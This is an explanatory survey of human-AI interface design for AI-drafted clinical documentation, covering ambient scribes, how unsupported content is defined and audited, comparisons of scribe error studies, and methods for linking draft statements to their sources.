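# Human-AI interface design in clinical documentation and decision support

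## From consultation to signed record

Clinical documentation is the written record of a patient's history, test results, diagnoses and care plan. Clinicians keep it in electronic health record (EHR) software. Since about 2023, many hospitals have connected this software to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text in response to an input. Hospitals use them to write visit notes, summaries of old records, replies to patients' messages, and advice on diagnosis or treatment. A clinician should read each text before it takes effect.

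In this setting, human-AI interface design means deciding what the screen shows when the clinician reads the text, what appears beside it, and what the clinician has to do before approving it. A *draft* is AI-written clinical text that a clinician has not yet approved. Its *source* is the material it should be based on, such as a transcript of the visit or the patient's earlier records. Checking a draft mostly means comparing it with its source, and how hard that is depends on how the software produced the draft and on what the reader already knows.

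### One visit through an ambient scribe

An ambient scribe is software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe how one works at OLVG, an Amsterdam hospital that uses the scribe built into Epic, a commercial EHR. The cardiologist opens the patient's chart on a desktop computer, asks whether the patient minds the computer listening in, and taps a phone that serves only as a microphone. When the visit ends, the phone uploads the audio, and a note appears in the chart 15 to 60 seconds later, sometimes with suggested orders. The cardiologist reads the note, corrects it and signs it.

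Errors can enter before any AI has run. A microphone picks up only what people say aloud, so a scribe that works from the conversation alone misses much of what matters in a cardiology visit, including unspoken drug doses, laboratory values and the results of earlier heart scans.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript. At OLVG, the software transcribed the drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and another drug, nebivolol, as a remark that the patient "reports no fun". A reader can easily spot mistakes this absurd, but a wrong dose that looks plausible is harder to catch. Karbalaie, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review*, point out that hospitals using scribes often have no human-verified transcript to compare with the automatic one. A draft can therefore match its transcript word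 for word and still be wrong about the patient.

The software also has to work out who said what. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) treats this speaker attribution as a separate source of error. If a woman mentions her own dizziness at her husband's appointment and the software attributes the remark to him, the doctor's list of possible diagnoses may change, and nothing in the note's wording will look odd.

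Next, a language model writes the note from the transcript. It can leave out a relevant fact (an omission) or write a statement that the source does not establish (unsupported content). Meijer and de Jong found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient had talked about a history of cancer. The software may have transcribed every word correctly, but the draft turned medical history into an instruction. Ekstrom adds two less obvious possible errors, a missing warning symptom and a problem list that has grown too long.

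Giving the model access to the chart helps with some of this. If the patient says only "diuretic", the software can match the word to the prescription on file, furosemide 20 mg once daily. But errors in an out-of-date medication list can then carry over into the new note.

The clinician then edits the draft. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026) collected clinicians' ratings of 494 drafts during a three-month pilot in Hawaii. The clinicians reported that 21.1% of the drafts needed no editing, and that 83.6% needed changes to less than a quarter of the text. The drafts may have been good, or the clinicians may have skimmed them. The ratings cannot separate these explanations because the same clinicians edited the drafts and judged their accuracy.

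Meijer and de Jong say that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and that they found this habit unsafe with AI drafts, which contain kinds of errors no one expects. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Psychologists and safety researchers know it well from software that gives a discrete recommendation, but Ekstrom regards its effect on a whole narrative note as an open empirical question.

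Signing makes the draft part of the record, and the clinician who signs takes full responsibility for it. From then on, other people treat the note as fact. Colleagues use it when they take over the patient, billing staff assign codes from it, and lawyers may cite it. Few of them could check it against the conversation, because OLVG's system deletes the audio after a week, and the vendor in the Hawaiian pilot deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. If a clinician signs a note that contains a misheard drug, the error can also reappear when another program uses that note to summarise the chart.

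### What the reader already knows

A visit note is the easiest of the four products to check because the clinician was in the room and can compare the note with memory. A doctor who remembers discussing a rash will probably notice if the note omits it, without opening the transcript. But memory fades over a full clinic, and clinicians are likely to remember the gist of a visit better than the exact dose or date.

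A summary of years of records is harder to check from memory than a note of a consultation the clinician has just held. A hospital doctor admitting a patient at night may never have met the person, and so can check the summary only against the records themselves, which it was meant to save the doctor from reading. Without reading them, the doctor is unlikely to notice false statements or omissions.

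*Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which the language model GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages, using the message, selected chart data and the last clinic note. The participants included nurses and pharmacists as well as physicians, so the person checking a reply had not necessarily written that note. Patients may also act on a strange sentence that a colleague reading it in a chart could question.

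Software that offers diagnostic or treatment advice is called *decision support*, and clinicians cannot tell from the chart alone whether its advice is right. They can check that the software used the correct potassium level, but must then judge whether the recommendation follows from it and suits the patient. Sometimes it only becomes clear weeks later whether the advice was right. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, use the term "verification burden" for the effort of checking AI output against one's own judgement. In their review of 21 studies, ambient scribes tended to lower clinicians' reported workload, while results for decision support and image-reading software were mixed, with some increases. They rate the certainty of the evidence on the latter two as very low.

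Commercial products do not keep these categories apart. Epic's scribe can suggest orders alongside the note. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Beth Israel Lahey Health taps Heidi for system-wide AI scribe rollout*, the scribe from the Australian company Heidi also lets clinicians review a patient's history before the appointment and applies billing codes after it. A clinician may therefore move within minutes from text they can check from memory to text they cannot, while the screen looks much the same.

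### Why hospitals adopt these tools

Hospitals are adopting AI scribes mainly because clinicians spend so much time typing. Zhao and colleagues cite estimates that each hour with patients brings almost two more hours of work in the EHR, some of it in the evening, which American doctors call "pajama time". Hospitals hope that scribes will cut this work and the burnout that goes with it. Beth Israel Lahey Health, a US hospital group, is extending Heidi's scribe to 6,000 clinicians.

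The best-known test is *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial from the University of California, Los Angeles. It assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months and covered 72,369 encounters, according to Karbalaie and colleagues. Physicians with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). For DAX the difference was 1.7%, which chance could easily explain. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the trial measured the effect of having a scribe available. The saving in visits where physicians used one may be larger.

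Zhao and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found a more favourable result. Across 14 of their 23 studies, AI tools lowered measures of workload and burnout by 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93), which by convention is a moderate effect. But results varied widely between studies. *I*², which estimates how much of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, was 75.3% for workload and 93.3% for time. None of the 23 studies was a randomised controlled trial. Zhao and colleagues also convert their result into a 72% reduction in the odds of burnout. This figure deserves little weight because the pooled data mix scales for effort, frustration and exhaustion, and the figure does not come from counting burned-out clinicians. The study of drafted replies found no significant change in the time spent answering messages.

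Much of the disagreement comes from the comparison that researchers chose. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation study, documentation time fell by 69.1%. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reports a much smaller reduction in real clinics. In a group of 3,442 physicians, scribe users went from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes of note-writing per visit, while colleagues without the scribe went from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. Without a control group, the scribe would have appeared to save half a minute per visit, but its users' time fell by only about 12 seconds more than their colleagues' did.

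Newer, larger studies find modest time savings. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic centres, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, about 10% less, and saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. Most had volunteered, so they may differ from colleagues who did not. *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* (Europa Press, October 2026) covered a study of 902 physicians and more than 1.6 million visits at Beth Israel Lahey Health. Time with the note open fell by 1.2 minutes per visit, and by 2.5 minutes among frequent users. Neither study found a significant reduction in after-hours work.

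Time with the note open includes time spent reading and correcting it, so the 1.2 minutes saved already accounts for whatever checking the physicians did. An interface safeguard that added 90 seconds to each review would make the average user slower than they were without the scribe.

The time saved on documentation may not shorten the day either. Tan and Heng (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, report on a Singapore hospital that placed observers in the room for 169 consultations instead of relying on computer logs. Documentation took 4.5 minutes with the scribe and 5.3 without it, but the total time per patient did not change significantly. Clinicians spent 77.1% of the visit looking at the patient with the scribe, up from 69.6% without it.

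The evidence on burnout is more favourable than the time savings alone would suggest, but weaker than the headlines imply. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study, found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report a randomised University of Wisconsin trial that took no money from the software company. According to the medical site Consultant360, work exhaustion fell, but professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had 160 volunteers try two products in random order, and personal and work burnout scores fell with both. The study can rank the two products, but it had no group without a scribe.

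Gong and colleagues pooled three studies and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved with scribe use. Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from an odds ratio of 0.06 to 3.82, so a hospital adopting a scribe could see burnout drop sharply or rise.

If the benefit is real, the minutes saved probably do not explain all of it. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-centre study, makes the same point in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. In the Hawaiian pilot, frequent users saved 13.6 logged minutes a day on notes, while many participants reported saving hours a week. Zhao and colleagues suggest that scribes relieve clinicians of having to listen, remember and compose all at once, which could feel like a large gain even when little time is saved. It is unknown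 whether checking the notes brings back some of that effort, because none of the 21 studies that Gong and colleagues reviewed measured verification burden with a validated instrument.

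## What counts as unsupported content

Checking a draft against its source requires a rule for deciding when the source supports a statement. Researchers often call an unsupported statement a hallucination, but they define the term very differently. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rates vary partly because of software quality and partly because of what each team chose to count.

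### Support, truth and inference

A statement in a draft is *supported* if the source, read as a whole, establishes it for a reader who understands medical language but knows nothing else about the patient. Any other statement is *unsupported content*, even if it is true.

Content is still supported if the draft rewords what the patient said without changing the meaning. For example, a draft can use "postprandial pain" for pain "after I eat", or list lisinopril when the patient said Zestril, a trade name for the same drug.

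Whether a statement is supported is separate from whether it is true. If a patient misremembers a dose and the draft repeats the mistake faithfully, the statement is supported but false. If a scribe guesses a patient's sex, the guess will often be correct, but it is still unsupported. Software that compares a draft with a transcript can test only for support. To check whether a statement is true, someone has to rely on the clinician's memory, ask the patient or look at another record.

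Clinical inferences are harder to classify. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a note involves interpretation, so a checker should accept any conclusion that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. They work for Augnito, which makes clinical documentation software. In their sample transcript, a man with burning stomach pain has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers. The AI-written note lists "Peptic ulcer disease", although the doctor never names a diagnosis.

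Vachhani and colleagues count that diagnosis as supported. Under the definition used here, it is a *reasonable clinical inference*, a conclusion that takes medical judgement as well as the source. The doctor may well have suspected an ulcer but may have wanted to see the test result before recording a diagnosis. The inference could belong in the note, provided the clinician knows the software made it.

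The rest of the sample note shows how easily a looser rule lets inventions through. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note gives him a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is a packet a day for a year, and nobody in the consultation said how many cigarettes he smoked. The paper's claim-by-claim comparison does not list this figure. It treats "Alert, in no acute distress" as an acceptable standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs. It also allows a suggestion to consider referral to a specialist because guidelines recommend one, although a guideline can show only that a referral would be sensible, not that this doctor planned it.

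### Four hard cases

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected hundreds of errors from three commercial scribes. Four of their examples show what the definition's phrase "the source establishes it" has to cover.

In a consultation about chest pain, the clinician asked about allergies, and the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording. The scribe wrote down a definite aspirin allergy. This statement is unsupported because nothing in the recording establishes it, even if the patient does have the allergy. It is also dangerous because doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack and might withhold it from this patient. A clinician who had heard the answer in the room could settle the matter in seconds if the screen showed the gap in the recording.

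In another case, a clinician on a telephone call said aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The scribe still produced a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. The description may match what the patient said, but the source does not establish that a clinician saw the rash. Colleagues give an observed finding more weight than a patient's account over the phone, so the source has to support both the fact and how someone learned it.

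A patient said that a pain "started yesterday", and the scribe dated it to August 9, 2026. Whether that date is supported depends on what counts as part of the source. A hospital's software has the date of the visit, which is enough to work out which day "yesterday" was. In the study, the scribes had only the date on which the researchers happened to play the recording. Fox and colleagues counted such dates as failures, but they accept that a scribe in a real clinic could legitimately work out the date. They add that the visit date does not supply a missing year in the same way. One scribe turned "last December" into December 2025, which did not fit the age the patient had given.

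In the last example, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The scribe wrote "Thumb spica applied". A program that searched the transcript for "thumb spica" might treat the statement as supported. The definition therefore requires reading the source as a whole, because a later sentence can cancel an earlier one.

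### Four classes of error

Audits of AI scribes often sort errors into four classes, taken from a patient-safety classification for generative AI. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) defines them roughly as follows.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The draft leaves out key information | An ear examination with no mention of which ear |
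| Addition | The draft contains inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | A drug said to be for flare-ups, when the patient had mentioned no recent flare-ups |
| Wrong output | The draft gives incorrect information | A contrast agent linked to the wrong test |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | The text is technically correct but does not suit the clinical context | A long passage about steroid injections that did not matter to the visit |

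The boundaries between error classes are loose. Irrelevant material could count as an addition or as irrelevant text. Biro and colleagues had two reviewers classify every error and discuss any disagreements. The retracted splint fits none of the classes well because the clinician did mention it before withdrawing the statement, and Fox and colleagues left it unclassified.

Unsupported content covers wrong outputs and additions that have no basis in the source. It doesn't cover omissions, which leave nothing in the draft to check, or misplaced text, which usually has support but sits under the wrong heading. Whether content is wrong or invented affects what the interface can show. If a dose is wrong, the software can show the clinician the sentence in which someone gave the right one, but if an allergy is invented, it can only report that it found no support.

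### A census of three scribes

The August 2026 study by Fox and colleagues is the most detailed public account of what commercial scribes get wrong when given the same consultations. The team works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, but it used none of the company's commercial products in the study and has published its prompts and findings.

The researchers tested three scribes, labelled A, B and C, on 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were recordings of British primary-care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios the team had written. Scribes B and C listened to replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats. One consultation produced a note from Scribe C only, so the total was 565 notes.

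Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then checked every note for errors in twelve passes. Eleven passes each covered a single kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented examination, and the last covered anything else. The model proposed 13,678 suspected errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of these separately. Both had the full note and transcript and were told to reject a suspected error if rejection was at all defensible. When they disagreed, a third model decided. After this review, 618 of the 5,898 suspected errors remained, about one in ten.

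Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contained at least one verified failure. The 618 findings include many duplicates because several passes could find the same mistake. The researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. Duplicates do not affect the share of notes with a failure.

That share depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings, 28.3% for the American visits and less than 20% for the scenarios the team wrote, including those with deliberate traps. It also differed between products, at 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, mainly because A worked from a transcript while the others worked from audio.

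None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding findings about invented identities lowers the share of notes with a failure to 27.3%, and also excluding converted dates lowers it to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%). These figures are not estimates for a hospital that connects its scribe to the chart, because a chart might also prevent or introduce other errors.

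The failures cluster in a few parts of the note. The largest group, with 111 findings from 33 consultations, concerns allergies and medication. In one case the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the scribe recorded 500 mg, half the maximum dose. Another scribe replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a third case, a scribe recorded the skin cream Cetraben as cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

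The next group is invented identities, with 93 findings. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the scribe described him as "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, and the scribe called them Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. In every verified case of this kind, the scribe filled a gap with a specific detail, but the study did not count how often scribes left gaps blank.

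In 53 findings, all from Scribe A, the note left out a working diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient. Another 44 findings involve the conversion of relative dates, and 42, from ten calls, involve examinations recorded for telephone consultations. In two smaller groups, totalling 46 findings, scribes recorded possibilities as facts. One scribe recorded a heart tracing as done before the clinic had booked it, and another listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. An AI model graded all but two of these 46 findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change care or safety.

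Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which suspected errors the models had accepted. A physician who co-wrote the study upheld 20 of 21 verified failures, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 of the others checked. These results suggest that few of the 618 are false alarms. But the samples also included 13 suspected errors that the models had rated highly important and still rejected, and the clinicians judged all of those genuine too. They accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, and the study's results don't show whether this is because nearly everything on the list was a real error or because clinicians tend to agree with a flag they are shown.

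The 31.3% figure is probably too low as a measure of all errors under this standard, because the review rejected some real errors and the search must have missed others. It is weak evidence about ordinary clinics, since no real patients took part and real consultations are longer and messier. The study did not measure how many of these errors a clinician would have caught before signing.

It also does not compare the scribes with human authors on the same consultations. The closest comparison is in a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which checked 98 clinician-written notes from the same British and American collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. One note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as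 a definite diagnosis. These averages cannot be compared with the 31.3%, because the team counted discrepancies using a different procedure, but they do show that a human-written note is not a reliable reference for judging an AI-written one.

### The same drafts under a different standard

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the instruction to reject whatever the models could defensibly reject. They had Claude Opus 5 review about a fifth of the notes again (115 notes with 1,295 suspected errors), with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction.

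The strict instruction tells the model to exclude paraphrase, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inference and anything clinically immaterial, and to reject a suspected error when uncertain. The lenient instruction tells it to accept a suspected error if a reasonable reviewer would want the text corrected before it enters the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice". "Lenient" refers to how readily the model accepts suspected errors, so the lenient standard is harder for the scribe to meet.

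| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors verified | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of verified errors from 9.3% to 79.0% for the same scribes and notes. The lenient review accepted every error that the two-model panel had accepted, plus 889 more. Replacing one strict model with another also doubled the share of notes with a failure, so the results depend heavily on the reviewer even with a careful written standard. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude's strict review made almost no difference.

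The choice of standard affects some kinds of error far more than others. In the full census, the strict review upheld 32.2% of suspected dose or measurement errors, which a reader can check by comparing two numbers. It upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions, which require a judgement about what the note should have contained. For text under the wrong heading, the share upheld in the sample rose from 4.3% under the strict instruction to 88.5% under the lenient one, because nearly all of this text was worth moving but a reviewer could nearly always defend leaving it in place.

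Schemes also differ on whether a fact counts as missing when it appears in an unexpected part of the note. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 re-examine 40 rejected omissions, and it attributed ten of the rejections to the fact being elsewhere in the note. Other schemes count a fact as missing if it is not in the section where a reader would look for it. An allergy mentioned only in the account of the patient's symptoms could therefore be counted as present under one scheme but missing under another.

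Vachhani and colleagues found a similar effect when they loosened the standard instead. They had an AI checker assess notes from 100 transcripts. At first it marked anything the speakers had not explicitly stated as a hallucination, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. They then told the checker to accept reasonable inferences and gave it a medical knowledge base, and the rate fell to 9.1%. Human annotators had found a rate of 10.4%, which the paper presents as evidence that the looser standard is right. But the two averages can match even if the checker and the annotators flag different statements. The new version also recognised drug synonyms and looked for evidence across the whole note, so the result does not show how much of the fall came from accepting inferences.

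Human reviewers do not provide a fixed standard either. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Three other audits

Other audits of AI-written notes used human reviewers, and each counted something different. Biro and colleagues tested two commercial scribes with scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud, and researchers read the patient's. The residents then reviewed the 44 resulting drafts and found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per draft, with at least one error in 31 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

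*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is based on real visits, unlike the simulations. During a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe and assessed 356 of them. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the assessed notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. In 5.3%, they found an error that risked serious harm if left uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

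The physicians judged drafts from their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards, and did not compare them with a transcript. The survey defined an omission as information "that you would have included" when writing the note without AI. Because physicians differ in what they usually include, two of them could give different answers about the same draft. A physician who had forgotten a detail also could not report it missing.

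In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used a stricter comparison. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note for evidence in the transcript, then checked whether each clinically relevant sentence of the transcript appeared in the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and the reviewers considered 44% of these serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were clinically relevant but missing from the note, and the reviewers considered 16.7% of these as serious.

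The 1.47% rate looks far better than the other results largely because it is calculated per sentence. Across the study's 450 notes, there were about four hallucinated sentences for every ten notes and nearly four omitted sentences per note. The rate also averages 18 ways of using one model, GPT-4, whose results varied widely. One version extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing and produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another, with a more structured prompt and no fact extraction, produced nine in 25 notes.

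| Audit | Who judged, and against what | Unit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Residents who had read the script aloud | Draft | 2.9 errors per draft; 70% had at least one |
| Taylor and colleagues | The treating physician, from memory | Note | Omission in 18%; hallucination in 11.5% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Two doctors, against the transcript | Sentence | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
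| Fox and colleagues | AI models told to reject, against the transcript | Note | 31.3% had a verified failure |

This table can't be used to rank the scribes, because the studies differ in their software, consultations, reviewers and units. Two of the results do share a unit. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that the physicians in California reported. This is mildly reassuring, but the methods differ so much that the match could be a coincidence.

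The audits differ on which error is most common. Omissions made up most of the errors that Biro and colleagues found, but only 23.1% of the verified failures in the census, behind wrong outputs (33.5%) and additions (29.3%). Much of this gap is due to the strict review, which upheld suspected omissions at a quarter of the rate for fabricated content. Fox and colleagues calculate that omissions would have been the largest class if the review had upheld both at the same rate. A hospital should not conclude from the census that omissions are a minor problem, especially as AI checkers detect them poorly.

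### Choosing a standard for the screen

An interface that marks doubtful statements has to apply one of these standards, even if its designers did not choose it deliberately. In the sample of 115 notes, the strict panel left an average of 1.2 findings per note, and most notes had none. The lenient review left 8.9, and almost every note had at least one. Both averages include duplicates, but the clinician's task would still be very different under the two standards. Clinicians who see several marks on every note will have little time to check each one. Under the strict standard, they may see no marks and assume that the note is clean, although this standard misses errors that clinicians consider genuine.

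Designers have to decide what counts as the source before choosing how strict to be. If a scribe takes a furosemide dose from the prescription on file, a checker that uses only the transcript will mark a correct dose as unsupported. If the checker also uses the chart, the screen should show that the dose came from there, because the patient may have stopped taking the drug.

A single threshold for the whole note also seems a poor choice. A strict standard of support makes sense for doses, allergies, examinations and completed treatments, even when the statement is plausible, because a reader can often check these against the source and a mistake can change what another clinician does. Applying the same standard to every medical synonym would fill the screen with unnecessary marks. Inferred diagnoses need to be handled separately, because marking them as errors would be wrong if the clinician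 agrees with them, and showing them as supported would hide the fact that nobody said them. The software could label them as inferences and prompt the clinician to confirm them.

The wording of a mark should also match what the software has tested. For the patient with chest pain, "allergy answer inaudible" is accurate and shows the clinician what to do next. "Incorrect allergy" would be a guess, because the patient may well be allergic to aspirin.

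## Linking each statement to its source

A clinician who doubts a line in a draft has to find the part of the source that confirms or contradicts it. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) recorded how long this takes without help. They gave 25 clinicians statements from summaries of hospital stays, along with each patient's notes as searchable PDFs, and asked whether the notes supported each statement. The clinicians made about 40,000 judgements in 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per statement. At that rate, a short summary containing 30 statements would take more than an hour to check.

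A *provenance link* connects a statement in a draft to the source passage that supposedly supports it, so the clinician can open the passage with a click or by hovering over the text instead of searching for it. The clinician still has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the statement.

### Document, sentence or phrase

The least precise links lead to a whole document. In an example from Microsoft, a clinician asks the chat assistant in Dragon Copilot, the company's clinical AI product, to find an email about a drug trial and summarise who can take part. The answer ends with a link to the email. This works for a short message, but with a twelve-page hospital letter, the reader would still have to do most of the searching. A single link after several sentences also doesn't show which of them it covers.

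With sentence-level links, the clinician selects a sentence in the draft and the software opens the source at a matching sentence or passage. But a sentence can mix supported and unsupported content. According to one AI-written summary in the study by Chung and colleagues, a patient needed a breathing tube and drugs to raise his blood pressure because of worsening septic shock. But he had the tube for a procedure, according to the nursing notes. A link from the whole sentence could lead to a note that confirms the drugs, and a hurried reader might assume it confirms the rest.

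Phrase-level linking gives each claim in a summary its own link to the source. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) presents a prototype for patients reading their own medical notes. When a reader hovers over the words "apart from an abnormal heart sound" in the summary, the prototype highlights the doctor's shorthand for a murmur in the original note. This precision requires more links, any of which could be wrong.

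A link can also identify a statement more precisely than its source. Stanford (2026) describes an in-house tool, MedAgentBrief, that drafts discharge summaries. According to the medical site epocrates, each statement links to its source note, but the clinician may still have to search that note for the supporting passage.

### Asking a language model for the links

Kambhamettu and colleagues made their links with a *prompt chain*, a series of instructions to a language model in which each step uses the previous step's output. First, they had GPT-4 write a short, plain-language summary of a medical note. Next, they prompted it to split the summary into claims that were as small as possible and together covered almost all of the text. Finally, they prompted it to match each claim to a passage in the note. The screen showed the summary and the note side by side, with the linked claims highlighted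 in light blue. Words without a highlight had no match, so a missing highlight could warn the reader that the words had no basis in the note.

The model selects the passages for these links after it writes the summary, so a link shows where a claim could have come from but does not record how the model wrote it.

Doctors training in clinical informatics reviewed 159 links from ten notes and found 129 (81%) completely correct. Another 18 had small differences in meaning. For example, the summary used "sore throat and cough" where the note had "rhinopharyngitis", which often but not always causes those symptoms. The remaining 12 were wrong, mostly because the summary contained a hallucination and the note had no source to link to, so the links were least reliable for the statements that most needed checking.

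A link from a false statement can still be useful if it leads to a passage on the same subject. One summary falsely stated that the doctor had requested extra tests to monitor blood pressure. The linked passage recorded stable blood pressure and an instruction to continue the current treatment, so a reader who followed the link could see the contradiction.

Splitting text into claims can introduce errors. Chung and colleagues describe a summary sentence stating that a chest X-ray, CT scans, a heart tracing and a heart ultrasound showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eye. A language model split this sentence into claims, one of which was that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eye. A heart ultrasound cannot detect such an infection. Software that checked this claim would be checking something that was not really in the summary.

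People can correct such mistakes, but checking takes too long for a hospital to do it for every visit. The experts who checked the summaries and links for Kambhamettu and colleagues typically took 10 to 25 minutes per summary, although the summaries were only about 150 words long and the notes about 300.

### Matching by similarity

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, used a cheaper method. Their software splits a clinical note into sentences and passes each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The software does the same with each sentence of the summary and compares the two by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

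cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

Here **u** is the vector for the summary sentence and **v** is the vector for a sentence in the note. To get **u** · **v**, the software multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the results. ‖**u**‖ is the length of **u**, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

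Each summary sentence links to the highest-scoring sentence in the note it came from. The software classes the summary sentence as "verified" if the score is 0.70 or more and "unverified" otherwise, but the link works either way. Parambath and colleagues chose the 0.70 threshold by having clinicians review the matches, and say they did not formally validate it.

A draft statement can score high even when it contradicts its source. Suppose the note has "stop metoprolol" (a drug that slows the heart) and the draft has "continue metoprolol". In the simplest kind of vector, each number counts how often one word appears. The phrases share one of their two words, so the cosine is 1/2, below the cut-off. If both include the dose, as in "stop metoprolol 50 mg twice daily" and "continue metoprolol 50 mg twice daily", they share five of their six words and the cosine rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. The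 draft then counts as verified even though it reverses the doctor's instruction, because the shared dose words raise the score.

An embedding model would give this pair a different score, because it learns its vectors from large amounts of text instead of counting words. It can match synonyms that a word count would miss. But its score still measures overall similarity, so two sentences about the same dose of the same drug would score as very similar.

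Cosine similarity is also a poor test of whether a note supports a drafted statement, because it gives the two sentences the same score whichever one is in the draft. A note that says "chest pain on exertion" establishes that the patient has chest pain, but a note that says only "chest pain" does not establish that exertion brings it on.

Similarity is much more useful for finding evidence than for judging it. In the metoprolol example, the link would take the clinician straight to the instruction to stop the drug, which they need to see. The label "verified" is misleading because it suggests that the clinician need not look, whereas "closest sentence in the note" would be accurate.

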